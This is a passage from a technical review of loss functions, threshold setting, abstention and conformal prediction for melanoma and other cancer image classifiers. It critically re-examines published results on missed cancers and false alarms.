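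The pattern is less clear-cut in neural networks, but experiments on skin images support it. In *On Impact of Loss Function on the Performance of Neural Networks*, May, Dondio and Caton (2026) trained three networks on dermoscopic pictures with about 55 benign lesions for every melanoma. One loss they tested, *logit adjustment*, raises the common class's score during training and removes that boost afterwards, so melanoma scores come out higher. With the network EfficientNet-B2, this loss had a recall of 78.8%, compared with 58.5% for focal loss, described below. Recall is another word for sensitivity, but the paper doesn't specify whether it covers melanomas alone or averages both classes. The areas under the curve were 0.890 and 0.891, so the two networks ranked lesions about equally well but differed in how many they flagged.

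The area ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91 across all nine combinations of network and loss. The test set had about 59 melanomas, so chance could easily explain that spread. The higher recall also came with worse calibration, as the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 2.3% to 9.1%.

The effect of weights can also fade during training. A large network can eventually classify every training picture correctly, which leaves few mistakes for the weights to magnify. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights changed a network's predictions on everyday photographs early in training, but that this effect faded. This may be why a 20-fold weight hardly changed the bowel-tissue results of Pereira and Cordeiro, whose networks went through the training pictures 200 times.

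Many developers give rarer classes more weight, regardless of how dangerous they are. In one comparison, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates made each class's weight inversely proportional to its number of pictures. HAM10000 has fewer dermatofibromas than melanomas, so a harmless dermatofibroma counts almost ten times as much as a melanoma. These weights still cut the critical error rate on ISIC 2018 from 39.1% to 25.7%, or from 120 missed cancers to 79 out of 307.

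### Focal loss

*Focal loss* puts more weight on pictures that the network finds hard:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y$$

With γ = 2, a common choice, focal loss multiplies a picture's cross-entropy loss by 0.01 if the model assigns the true diagnosis a probability of 90%, and by 0.64 if it assigns 20%. The second picture's loss is then about 980 times the first's, compared with 15 times under cross-entropy. This keeps thousands of easy moles from outweighing the difficult lesions in training.

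Focal loss depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the true diagnosis, so it treats mistaking a mole for a melanoma the same as mistaking a melanoma for a mole. It did not reduce missed cancers on ISIC 2018, where Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report a critical error rate of 39.4%, or 121 misses, one more than with ordinary cross-entropy. They still use focal loss as the main baseline for their own method, although it is a weak one.

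### Losses that follow a family tree

In the first section's example, a melanoma given a probability of 0.2 had a loss of 1.61 whether the other 0.8 went to basal cell carcinoma or to a mole. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, proposed a loss that separates these cases. *Hierarchical cross-entropy* arranges the diagnoses in a tree and splits each probability into steps. With two levels, the loss is

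$$L = -\lambda_1 \ln p(\text{group}) - \lambda_2 \ln p(\text{diagnosis} \mid \text{group})$$

where the group is benign or malignant. The weights shrink with distance from the top of the tree, so a mistake about the group counts for more. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. If the 0.8 went to basal cell carcinoma, the whole probability is on the malignant side, the first term is zero and the loss is 0.80. If it went to a mole, the malignant side has only 0.2 and the loss is 1.61.

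The loss is also 1.61 for a picture of a mole when the classifier gives mole a probability of 0.2 and melanoma 0.8. The tree separates benign from malignant but doesn't penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm. A developer could add that extra penalty by giving malignant pictures a larger λ₁, which is class weighting applied one level up the tree.

Bertinetto and colleagues also tried *soft labels*, which change the target instead of the loss. Ordinary training aims for 100% on the true diagnosis, while soft labels give related diagnoses a share:

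$$\text{target for } A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

Here C is the true diagnosis and d is the distance between two diagnoses in the tree. For skin, d could be 0 for the same diagnosis, 0.5 for different diagnoses in the same group and 1 for diagnoses in different groups. With β = 4 and the seven ISIC diagnoses, the target for a melanoma is 74% melanoma, 10% for each of the other two malignant diagnoses and about 1.4% for each benign one.

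This is a problem for a clinic that sets its threshold by cost. The training target for a mole assigns a 3.8% probability to malignancy, so even a network that could identify every mole perfectly would learn to give each one a 3.8% chance of being malignant. A clinic using NICE's 3% as its threshold would flag every mole.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues found this kind of damage when they retested both ideas on large collections of images of everyday objects and of plants and animals (*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, 2021). With β = 4, soft labels had a calibration error of 57% on the everyday objects, compared with 1.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. Recalibration reduced this only to 11%.

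Karthik and colleagues also found that the apparent gain in safety came largely from the way researchers measured it. A popular score averages severity over only the pictures a classifier gets wrong. If a classifier that makes 10 mistakes of severity 2 starts making another 10 of severity 1, its average falls from 2 to 1.5, although nothing has improved. They found that the hierarchical methods had mostly added mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones stayed about the same.

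Their alternative was to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, as in the earlier matrix for urgent and routine appointments. This helped only slightly for the single top answer because, as they prove, the rule never overturns an answer with a probability above 50% when the costs are symmetric and taken from a tree. But costs for cancer aren't symmetric. If a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the same rule would flag a lesion rated 90% likely to be a mole and 10% likely to be malignant, so it has far more room to help.

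(For skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe a 2025 system by Yu and colleagues that extends the hierarchical approach with a decision tree, favouring less severe mistakes.)

### Risk-Calibrated Learning

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates object that tree distances are symmetric, and their own method, Risk-Calibrated Learning, is not. It multiplies cross-entropy by a penalty that depends on the true diagnosis y and on the network's current top answer ŷ:

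$$L = M_{y,\hat{y}} \times (-\ln p_y)$$

The table of penalties, M, has three values in the version they recommend:

| | Top answer benign | Top answer malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion is benign | 1 | 5 |
| Lesion is malignant | 20 | 1 |

Take a melanoma that the network rates as 70% mole, 20% melanoma and 10% basal cell carcinoma. The top answer is a mole, so the penalty is 20 and the loss is 20 × 1.61 = 32.2. Training lowers the loss by changing the scores behind these probabilities. For cross-entropy, the slope for each score is its probability, minus 1 for the true diagnosis. The penalty multiplies all three slopes by 20. Here is the effect of subtracting one hundredth of the slope from each score:

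| | Mole | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Slope, cross-entropy | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slope, Risk-Calibrated Learning | 14 | −16 | 2 |
| Probability after, cross-entropy | 69.7% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Probability after, Risk-Calibrated Learning | 64.7% | 24.9% | 10.4% |

(In practice, a step changes the network's internal numbers, and the scores move as a result.)

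The penalty makes the training step larger but doesn't change its direction. The step still lowers the score for basal cell carcinoma, even though that answer would have sent the patient to a specialist, so the penalty doesn't steer the network towards a safer wrong answer. Unlike class weighting, the penalty counts a melanoma 20 times only while the network's top answer is benign. It drops to 1 once a malignant diagnosis scores highest.

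That sudden drop can keep a two-class network's ratings near 50% for groups of lesions with very different proportions of cancers. Imagine 100 lesions that look alike to the network, 10 of them cancers. While the network rates them just below 50%, the 10 cancers push the rating up with a combined weight of 200 and the 90 benign lesions push it down with a weight of 90, so it rises. Just above 50%, the cancers have a weight of 10 and the benign lesions 450, so it falls back. The rating therefore stays near 50%. If 80 of the 100 were cancers, the weights would be 1,600 against 20 just below 50% and 80 against 100 just above it, so the rating would also stay near 50%.

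In this idealised case, the loss pushes every group with a true risk between about 5% and 83% towards the same rating, so no later threshold could separate them. Real networks partly memorise their training pictures and may never reach this state, but the possibility is a reason to check whether the method harms the ranking. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report neither AUC nor calibration.

### Results on skin, prostate and breast images

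They compared the method with focal loss on two kinds of network. ResNet-50 is a conventional design that builds up a picture from local details, while ViT-B16 is a *vision transformer*, which compares all parts of the picture with one another. Each cell gives the figure for focal loss, then for Risk-Calibrated Learning:

| Images | Network | Critical error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | ResNet-50 | 39.4% → 18.2% | 80.9% → 76.1% |
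| ISIC 2018 (skin) | ViT-B16 | 43.3% → 24.1% | 76.3% → 69.0% |
| SICAPv2 (prostate) | ResNet-50 | 9.1% → 6.2% | 63.6% → 69.3% |
| SICAPv2 (prostate) | ViT-B16 | 10.7% → 0.8% | 71.1% → 57.8% |
| BreaKHis (breast) | ResNet-50 | 2.95% → 2.36% | 53.8% → 56.0% |
| BreaKHis (breast) | ViT-B16 | 0.89% → 0.59% | 54.8% → 47.8% |

The critical error rate fell in every case. The paper emphasizes the vision transformer's prostate result, a relative reduction of 92.4%, from 158 misses to 12 among 1,478 cancerous test patches. It suggests that transformers adapt better to such penalties because they use information from the whole image. But accuracy dropped by 13.3 points while misses fell by 146, so the network must have made at least 340 more mistakes of other kinds, either wrong grades or false alarms. The paper doesn't count false alarms separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came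 from labeling more patches as cancerous.

The prostate result with ResNet-50 is better evidence. Misses fell from 134 to 92 while accuracy and macro F1 both rose, which is hard to explain by over-flagging alone. But this is still a single comparison against focal loss, with no confidence interval and no baseline with an adjusted decision threshold.

On BreaKHis, the models already missed few cancers, so the new method had little room to improve. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 339 malignant images, of which ResNet-50 missed 10 with focal loss and 8 with the new method, so the headline 20% reduction is a difference of two images. The transformer's misses fell from three to two, but its accuracy fell by seven points.

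The authors also varied the penalties. On ISIC 2018 with ResNet-50:

| Training | Penalty for false alarm / missed cancer | Critical error rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | none | 39.4% | 0.692 |
| Cross-entropy | none | 39.1% | 0.649 |
| Risk-Calibrated, uniform | 10 / 10 | 32.6% | 0.650 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | by class frequency | 25.7% | 0.633 |
| Risk-Calibrated, recommended | 5 / 20 | 18.2% | 0.595 |
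| Risk-Calibrated, sparse | 1 / 20 | 3.6% | 0.455 |

The uniform version, which penalises both mistakes equally, helped much less than the asymmetric ones. The authors conclude that the asymmetry is essential, and for their purpose it is. But the results look much like those from lowering a single classifier's threshold, with fewer missed cancers and nearly always a lower F1. Weighted cross-entropy misses 23 more cancers than the recommended version but has a higher F1, so neither is better on both measures.

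### Counting the false alarms

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates break the errors down further for ResNet-50 on ISIC 2018. Between focal loss and the new method, missed cancers fell from 121 to 56 and mix-ups within a group from 113 to 109, while false alarms rose from 176 to 252. These counts don't match the reported accuracies. On the test set of 1,512 pictures, focal loss's accuracy of 80.9% means 289 errors, but its three counts add up to 410. The new method's accuracy of 76.1% means 361 errors, but its counts add up to 417.

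Both sums work exactly if the missed cancers are left out: 113 + 176 = 289 and 109 + 252 = 361. The 176 and 252 therefore most likely include all mistakes between benign and malignant, in either direction. Subtracting the missed cancers would leave 55 false alarms with focal loss and 196 with the new method, so false alarms would have more than tripled instead of rising by 43%.

At 6% prevalence, with the error rates unchanged, 1,000 urgent referrals would give:

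| | Missed cancers | False alarms, as published | False alarms, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 24 | 137 | 43 |
| Risk-Calibrated Learning | 11 | 197 | 153 |
| False alarms per extra cancer found | | 4.7 | 8.7 |

By either count, the trade is worthwhile for a clinic that accepts 20 or more false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. The conversion is approximate because the malignant group here includes actinic keratosis and the 6% figure doesn't. The trade also suggests that using the top answer was a very poor setting for focal loss, since it missed 24 of 60 patients with cancer and a lower threshold could find half of those 24 with a handful of extra appointments for each one found.

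Assuming that the scores of cancers and of benign lesions both follow bell curves with the same spread gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms a lower threshold on the focal-loss network would have caused. With the recalculated counts, lowering the threshold until the network missed only 56 cancers would give about 177 false alarms, slightly fewer than the new method's 196. With the published counts, it would give about 408, far more than 252. The claim of a better trade-off therefore depends on which counts are right, and the recalculated ones, which fit the accuracies, don't support it. The authors could replace this estimate with a real count, without retraining anything, by adding up the malignant probabilities for each test picture and moving the threshold.

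### Reward tables and reinforcement learning

In an earlier project, *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues did compare a new kind of training with moved thresholds on the same skin images. They started with a network trained on HAM10000. Three dermatologists agreed on a table with a reward or penalty for each combination of true diagnosis and answer, on the principle that overlooking a melanoma should carry a larger penalty than overlooking another skin cancer.

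A second, smaller network then learned from the table by *reinforcement learning*, trying out answers and adjusting to the rewards. It used the first network's probabilities and internal description of the picture to estimate the reward for each possible answer, then chose the answer with the highest estimate.

Sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5% (from 105 to 136 of the 171 melanomas in the ISIC 2018 test set), and sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from about 79% to 87%. Wrong diagnoses also rose, from 298 to 333 out of 1,511.

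For a single lesion, a clinic could calculate the answer with the highest expected reward directly from the probabilities, as with the earlier cost matrix. If the probabilities are good, reinforcement learning does not improve on this calculation. Barata and colleagues tested this by asking ten experts for both rewards and thresholds and comparing the two approaches in three situations.

In the simplest scenario, the only options were to remove a lesion or dismiss it. A 50% cut-off on the probability of malignancy selected 78.2% of malignant lesions for removal. The experts' thresholds raised this to 88.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88.0%. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4% with the 50% cut-off, 85.4% with the experts' thresholds and 82.5% with reinforcement learning, and the difference between the last two could have been chance.

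Risk-Calibrated Learning was tested on the same 307 malignant lesions, where it removed many misses. Its sensitivity was 81.8%, lower than the 88.9% from moving thresholds. The two projects used different networks and different settings for false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it shows that moving thresholds can reach sensitivity in that range.

The next comparison added local treatment, which suits actinic keratosis, as a management option. The program now based its choice on the top diagnosis instead of a 50% cut-off, and it chose the wrong management for 21.8% of malignant lesions (67 lesions). Reinforcement learning reduced that to 13.4% (41 lesions), and thresholds reduced it to 5.2% (16 lesions).

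Reinforcement learning did best in the third situation, monitoring people with many moles. The 524 patients had 7,375 lesions, including 55 melanomas that were still in the outermost layer of skin or had barely grown below it. The program's options for each lesion were to dismiss it, have it removed or have it photographed again later.

| | Melanomas removed | Patients who lost more than three benign lesions |
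|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 23 |

It would also have monitored another 11 melanomas, at the price of monitoring 3,045 benign lesions.

The reinforcement model had two advantages besides its rewards. It compared each lesion with the patient's others, which helps because a person's moles tend to resemble one another and a melanoma often stands out. It was also trained on lesions from this group of patients, using cross-validation so that it was never tested on lesions it had trained on. The network used with the thresholds was trained only on HAM10000 and judged each lesion alone. A fairer test would have given an ordinary network the same pictures and the same comparison between moles, then applied a threshold. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that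 new information about the patient can help find melanomas that changing the threshold would miss.

Barata and colleagues themselves call reinforcement learning "not necessarily the best solution". They point out that, unlike a threshold, it needs retraining whenever preferences change. They also found that changing the reward table made little difference or worsened results, a drawback for a clinic that wants to set its own values.

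### Direct tests of losses against thresholds

The cleanest comparison is *Misaligned by Design* (2025), in which the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues used chest X-rays and everyday photographs. They trained one version of each network with a weight of 99 on a chosen class, such as pneumonia. They trained the other without weights, then applied the factor of 99 to its output probabilities. They ran every version five times and scored both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the version trained on it.

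Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven settings, including a 7% reduction for pneumonia. When the researchers scored final decisions instead of probabilities, it was better in five settings, mostly by small margins, and tied in two.

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights reduce how much the network can lower its loss by learning to tell cases apart. With a weight of 99, the best rating is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance, so learning to tell the two apart barely lowers the loss. Under ordinary training the best ratings are 10% and 50%, and learning the difference lowers the loss much more. The same should apply more mildly to the weights of 20 that researchers use for skin, but Autor and colleagues did not test skin or tissue images.

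Volk and Singer (2021), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems*, tested both and got the opposite result. They separated melanomas from all other lesions in HAM10000, counting a missed melanoma as 24 false alarms. The total penalty was 1,090 with weighted training, 1,895 with ordinary training and 2,000 with an adjusted threshold. It was lowest, at 959, with their own method, which keeps correcting the weights during training by checking the penalty on separate images. On breast tissue, with a missed cancer counting as 7.5 false alarms, the penalty was 1,990 with weighted training and 3,492 with an adjusted threshold.

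However, something went wrong with the study's thresholds. On HAM10000, the cost was 2,000 and the accuracy 11.83% at all three cost ratios tried, the same results a program would get by flagging every picture. At a ratio of 8, leaving the threshold at 50% would have reduced the cost to 1,001, and any search for the lowest-cost threshold should have considered that option. The same thing happened with photographs of plant leaves, where accuracy fell from 98.4% to 32.3%, exactly the share of leaves in the flagged class. On breast tissue, accuracy stayed at 86% however high the cost of a miss was set, so the threshold can't have added many false alarms. The study is evidence of little except that weights can beat a badly chosen threshold.

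Outside medicine, the evidence on balance favours adjusting the threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) says studies across many datasets have settled that this is useful. It cites a 2024 comparison in which adjusting the threshold worked more consistently than class weights or SMOTE, a method that creates extra examples of the rare class by blending real ones.

To show that a new loss works better than ordinary cross-entropy on skin-lesion or tissue-slide images, a developer could train several classifiers with each loss, set every classifier's threshold on a validation set for the same cost ratio, and compare false alarms at equal sensitivity. None of the new losses for skin and tissue images described here has passed that test.

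### When the training labels are wrong

A weight of 20 also multiplies the effect of every benign lesion mislabelled as cancer. Pereira and Cordeiro measured this by flipping a random 20% or 40% of the training labels for small versions of the HAM10000 pictures, leaving the test labels alone. The training set had 1,366 malignant and 5,641 benign pictures. After 20% of the labels were flipped, about 1,093 malignant pictures and 1,128 benign ones were labelled malignant. More than half of the pictures with that label were therefore benign, and each counted 20 times.

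| Labels flipped | Weight on cancers | Missed, of 392 | False alarms, of 1,613 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 123 | 373 | 0.798 |
| 20% | 20 | 157 | 465 | 0.724 |
| 40% | 1 | 59 | 910 | 0.688 |
| 40% | 20 | 141 | 857 | 0.586 |

With clean labels, the same weight reduced missed cancers but increased false alarms. With 20% of labels flipped, it increased both. At 40%, the unweighted network missed only 59 cancers because it was classifying most benign lesions as malignant.

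Methods designed for unreliable labels did better. In *co-teaching*, two networks train together, and each selects images that seem correctly labelled for the other to learn from. With 20% of the labels flipped, this raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.843, but adding the 20-fold weight lowered it to 0.825. The weight lowered the AUC of all five methods at that noise level, so the most promising approach in these results is co-teaching without weights, followed by adjusting the threshold. Pereira and Cordeiro didn't adjust thresholds, so they didn't test this combination.

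They recommend combining weights with UNICON, a method that picks equal numbers of images that look reliable from each class. At 20% noise, this missed only 9 cancers but also flagged 59% of benign lesions as malignant. There is some doubt about the figures because, without flipped labels, UNICON and another method, DivideMix, have identical skin results to three decimal places, both with and without weights. Two different methods are unlikely to produce such a match.

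Randomly flipping labels is harsher than real mislabeling and produces a different kind of error. In the German study of suspected melanomas, the expert panel switched about 5% of diagnoses between mole and melanoma. Pathologists' mistakes also tend to fall on lesions that look like both, where a network can't easily detect a wrong label.

Bad labels still cause errors when a developer moves the threshold, but the errors are easier to correct. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a network that has learned the flipped labels accurately will give a 20% risk to a lesion with no true risk, and about 23% to one with a true risk of 4.8%. A 4.8% threshold would therefore flag everybody, and the developer should use about 23% instead. The developer can find this threshold with a modest set of cases that several pathologists have read, without relabelling the thousands of pictures used in training.

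## Correcting or withholding predictions after training

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can use software to change predictions that look wrong. The software can also withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person, which researchers call *abstention*. Most of these methods use only the probabilities that the network already produces. They take little work to add, but they can't distinguish a melanoma from a mole if the network gave both the same probabilities.

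### Flipping suspicious answers

The correction pipeline of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates puts two small models behind an ordinary network. Both are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Their only input is the network's list of probabilities, seven for a skin lesion. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The network gives its most probable diagnosis.
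2. An error detector predicts whether that diagnosis is wrong. If it predicts no error, the diagnosis stands.
3. If it predicts an error, another model predicts whether the mistake crosses the line between benign and malignant. If not, the diagnosis stands.
4. If so, the program switches to the most probable diagnosis on the other side of the line.

Suppose the network gives a lesion 45% for basal cell carcinoma, 40% for benign keratosis and 15% for a mole. If both models predict that the network's top choice is wrong, the program reports benign keratosis instead, clearing a lesion that the network had flagged as malignant.

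On ISIC 2018, mistakes across the line fell by 34%, from 220 to 145. On the prostate patches of SICAPv2, they fell by 12.6%, from 191 to 167. Splitting these totals gives very different pictures:

| | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| False alarms | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant, but wrong type or grade | 30 | 27 | 479 | 487 |
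| Benign, but wrong type | 64 | 78 | – | – |
| Correct diagnoses | 1,198 | 1,262 | 1,452 | 1,468 |

For skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and missed cancers rose by three. All 64 of the extra correct diagnoses were of benign lesions, while the number of malignant lesions with the right diagnosis stayed the same. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates write that the pipeline intercepted severe errors, such as a malignant lesion called benign, and turned some of them into milder ones, but on balance that didn't happen for skin cancers.

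The pipeline removed 78 false alarms and added three missed cancers, which is 26 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. If a missed cancer is weighted as 20 false alarms, the pipeline slightly lowers the weighted error total on this test set, from 1,493 to 1,475. At any weight above 26, including the 32 implied by NICE's referral threshold, the total is higher with the pipeline than without it.

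That break-even point applies to a test set in which about a fifth of the lesions are malignant. Among urgent referrals where 6% have cancer, the same error rates would mean about 61 fewer false alarms and 0.6 more missed cancers per 1,000 people, so the break-even ratio would be about 104. The difference of three lesions could also be due to chance. Still, this pipeline should not be used on skin lesions to reduce missed cancers.

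The pipeline does seem to miss fewer cancers than a higher threshold would for the same number of false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for focal loss, raising the threshold until only 75 false alarms remained would have left about 108 missed cancers, compared with the pipeline's 70. The seven probabilities may therefore contain useful information that is lost when only the top answer is kept. But an ordinary network trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions classified 89.4% of them correctly, nearly as many as the pipeline's 90.4%.

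The pipeline also gives clinics no threshold to adjust, because it returns a diagnosis without a new probability of cancer. A developer could instead train one small model to turn the same seven probabilities into a single probability of cancer. Each clinic could then set the threshold according to how much worse it considers a missed cancer than a false alarm.

On the prostate data, the pipeline missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, so it is better there however the two errors are weighted. It still missed 115 of 1,478 cancerous patches.

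The error detector is the weak part. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.42 on skin and 0.09 on prostate tissue. Its published precision and F1 imply that it caught about 39% of the wrong skin diagnoses and 10% of the wrong prostate diagnoses. One likely reason is that it learned from the network's answers on the images used to train the network, where mistakes are rarer and may look different.

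On skin-lesion images, the detector flagged roughly 180 of the 1,512 diagnoses, and about 120 of those flagged were wrong. Having a clinician review the flagged images seems better than flipping their diagnoses automatically.

### When to withhold an answer

The usual abstention rule sends a case to a clinician if the network's highest probability is below a cut-off, say 90%. This rule is flawed for cancer because it uses the same cut-off for benign and malignant predictions. A lesion with a 9% chance of being cancer would be cleared without a clinician seeing it, although 9% is well above any threshold that seemed defensible for skin.

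Carse et al. (2021), in *Robust Selective Classification of Skin Lesions with Asymmetric Costs*, base the decision on expected costs instead. Let p be the probability of cancer, R the cost ratio and h the cost of passing a case to a clinician, measured in false alarms. Clearing the lesion has an expected cost of Rp and flagging it has one of 1 − p. The program should pass the case on when

$$\min(Rp,\ 1-p) > h$$

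and otherwise take the cheaper of the two actions. With R = 20 and h = 0.2, it clears lesions up to 1%, flags those from 80% and passes on everything in between.

The value of h decides whether abstention is worth having at all. With R = 20, the left side of the rule never exceeds 0.95, so if a clinician's review costs as much as a false alarm, the program should never abstain. A skin clinic that gives every flagged patient an appointment gains nothing from a third pile of patients who also get one. It gains if a dermatologist can settle the doubtful cases from the photographs in a couple of minutes. (The rule also assumes that the clinician is right. If not, the expected harm of the clinician's mistakes belongs in h.)

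Carse et al. trained networks on melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and moles from ISIC 2019, a larger successor to the 2018 collection, counting a missed cancer as 1, 10 or 50 false alarms. They compared ordinary networks with SelectiveNet, which has an extra output trained to pick which pictures to refuse. Their version kept SelectiveNet's training but discarded that output afterwards and refused pictures by expected cost. This lowered the average cost per accepted picture by about 0.1 false alarms when a missed cancer counted for more than a false alarm and the program refused at least a fifth of the pictures. There was no such gain when the two errors counted equally.

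Training the network to refuse a particular share of pictures didn't help. The version trained to accept every picture had the lowest cost on pictures of familiar diagnoses, even when it later refused up to 80% of them.

Another way to find doubtful cases is to use an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose five networks put a lesion's probability of being malignant at 3%, 2%, 4%, 3% and 28%. Four would clear it at a threshold of 5%, but the average is 8%, and the disagreement is itself a reason to have someone look. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network, run many times with random parts switched off. Carse et al. found that averaging 100 such runs made almost no difference on familiar diagnoses, although the spread between runs helped with diagnoses missing from training. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image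 Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which elaborate measures of uncertainty didn't consistently beat the confidence of a single network.

### Plotting errors against the share passed on

To judge any of these rules, a developer can rank the test cases from most to least doubtful, pass on a growing share and count the mistakes left with the machine. Here is an invented example that starts from setting B, with 60 cancers among 1,000 referrals:

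| Share passed to a clinician | Missed cancers left | If chosen at random | False alarms left | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 282 | 282 |
| 10% | 4 | 5.4 | 220 | 254 |
| 20% | 3 | 4.8 | 165 | 226 |
| 40% | 2 | 3.6 | 80 | 169 |

The plot should show missed cancers and false alarms as separate lines, because a single accuracy line would mostly reflect the false alarms. It should also include the random line, since passing on a random 40% of cases removes about 40% of the mistakes. Another line should add the clinician's mistakes to those that remain. If the clinician misses one of the four cancers passed on, the total for the last row is three missed cancers.

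Error rates among the accepted cases can mislead. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that withholding low-confidence predictions reliably raised average accuracy but could leave some groups no better off, or worse. For example, suppose a classifier reads 20 melanomas of a rare type and misses four of the ten low-confidence cases and six of the ten high-confidence ones. Withholding the low-confidence predictions raises the miss rate from 50% to 60%, even though the classifier now misses six melanomas instead of ten. Reports should therefore give both counts and rates for each type of cancer.

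Ajabani et al. (2025), in *Enhancing skin lesion classification*, tested replacing some of a network's answers with clinicians' answers on 150 dermoscopic images that 69 experienced clinicians had also assessed. They sorted the images by the network's score, kept its answers for the top and bottom quarters, and used the answers of randomly chosen clinicians for the middle half. They repeated the random draw 1,000 times and averaged the results.

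The mixture had a sensitivity of 78.2%, compared with 76.5% for the average clinician at a similar false-alarm rate. At a similar sensitivity, its false-alarm rate was 18.2%, compared with 19.6% for the average clinician. The pictures included at most 49 malignant lesions, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to less than one additional cancer detected. People answered half of the cases, although the paper describes "minimal human involvement".

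The area under the curve, however, fell from 0.822 for the network alone to 0.772 for the mixture. Part of that drop may come from the measure, since a clinician's yes or no doesn't rank lesions as finely as a probability does. The network's own area under the curve was 0.664 on the middle half and 0.917 on the confident half, so its confidence does carry information. Even in the confident half, a randomly chosen cancer scored below a randomly chosen benign lesion about 8% of the time, and no clinician saw those pictures.

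### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and sets the cut-off so that the set omits the true answer no more often than an agreed limit. Cut-offs chosen by eye come with no guarantee about how many cancers will be missed. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) applies conformal prediction to whole-slide images of lung tissue.

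Suppose a hospital wants a guarantee for cancers alone, with a limit of 5%:

1. It collects 200 cancers that the network never trained on, the *calibration set*.
2. It gives each one a score of 1 − p, where p is the network's probability of cancer. A high score means that the cancer looked harmless to the network.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 201 \times 0.95 \rceil = 191$$

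where n is the number of calibration cancers, α is the limit and the brackets mean rounding up.

4. For a new lesion, "cancer" stays in the set if the lesion's score is no higher than the 191st smallest.

If a new cancer comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the joint ranking. At least 191 of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the chance that the score falls there is at least 191/201, or just over 95%.

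If the 191st score is 0.97, "cancer" stays in the set of every lesion with at least a 3% probability of cancer. The hospital can set a cutoff for "benign" in the same way, using benign lesions. If that keeps "benign" in the set up to a 60% probability of cancer, lesions below 3% get only "benign" and the patient goes home, lesions above 60% get only "cancer", and those in between get both labels and go to a clinician. The cost rule gives the same three-way split, but uses prices instead of limits on error rates.

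### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability distribution of the calibration cases and the new case does not depend on their order. A new camera or a different mix of patients can violate this assumption, and so can counting ten pictures of one melanoma as ten cancers. A guarantee made separately for cancers still holds if the share of cancers changes, provided the new cancers are of the same kind as those in the calibration set.

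Standard conformal prediction guarantees a maximum error rate only for all cases combined, which is dangerous here. Among 1,000 referrals, a 5% limit allows 50 prediction sets that omit the true answer, and most of the 60 cancers could be among them. Mehrtens and colleagues saw a milder case of this on HAM10000. The overall guarantee held, but the sets contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for moles.

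Even the separate guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and a hospital normally has one. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters on patches of colon tissue, aiming for prediction sets that contained the right tissue type 90% of the time. With ten calibration patches, 19% of calibration sets led to prediction sets that contained the right type less than 85% of the time. With 200 patches, that shortfall disappeared.

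For the 200 cancers above, Kladny and colleagues' formula for one fixed calibration set gives a 45% chance that the true miss rate is over 5%. The hospital can be 95% sure only that the rate is below about 8%. It would need to use the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st to be at least 95% sure of staying under 5%, which lowers the threshold for including "cancer" and raises more false alarms. With fewer than 19 calibration cancers, no cut-off can support a 5% limit, so "cancer" would have to stay in every set.

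This problem affects rare cancers first. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) describes a system for ISIC 2019 that picks an action from each set of possible diagnoses and counts how often a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma would get only routine follow-up. Adding a penalty for that mistake cut its rate from 1.84% to 0.66%, averaged over ten random choices of calibration cases. The penalty also made the sets less specific, with an average of 6.2 of the eight possible diagnoses in each.

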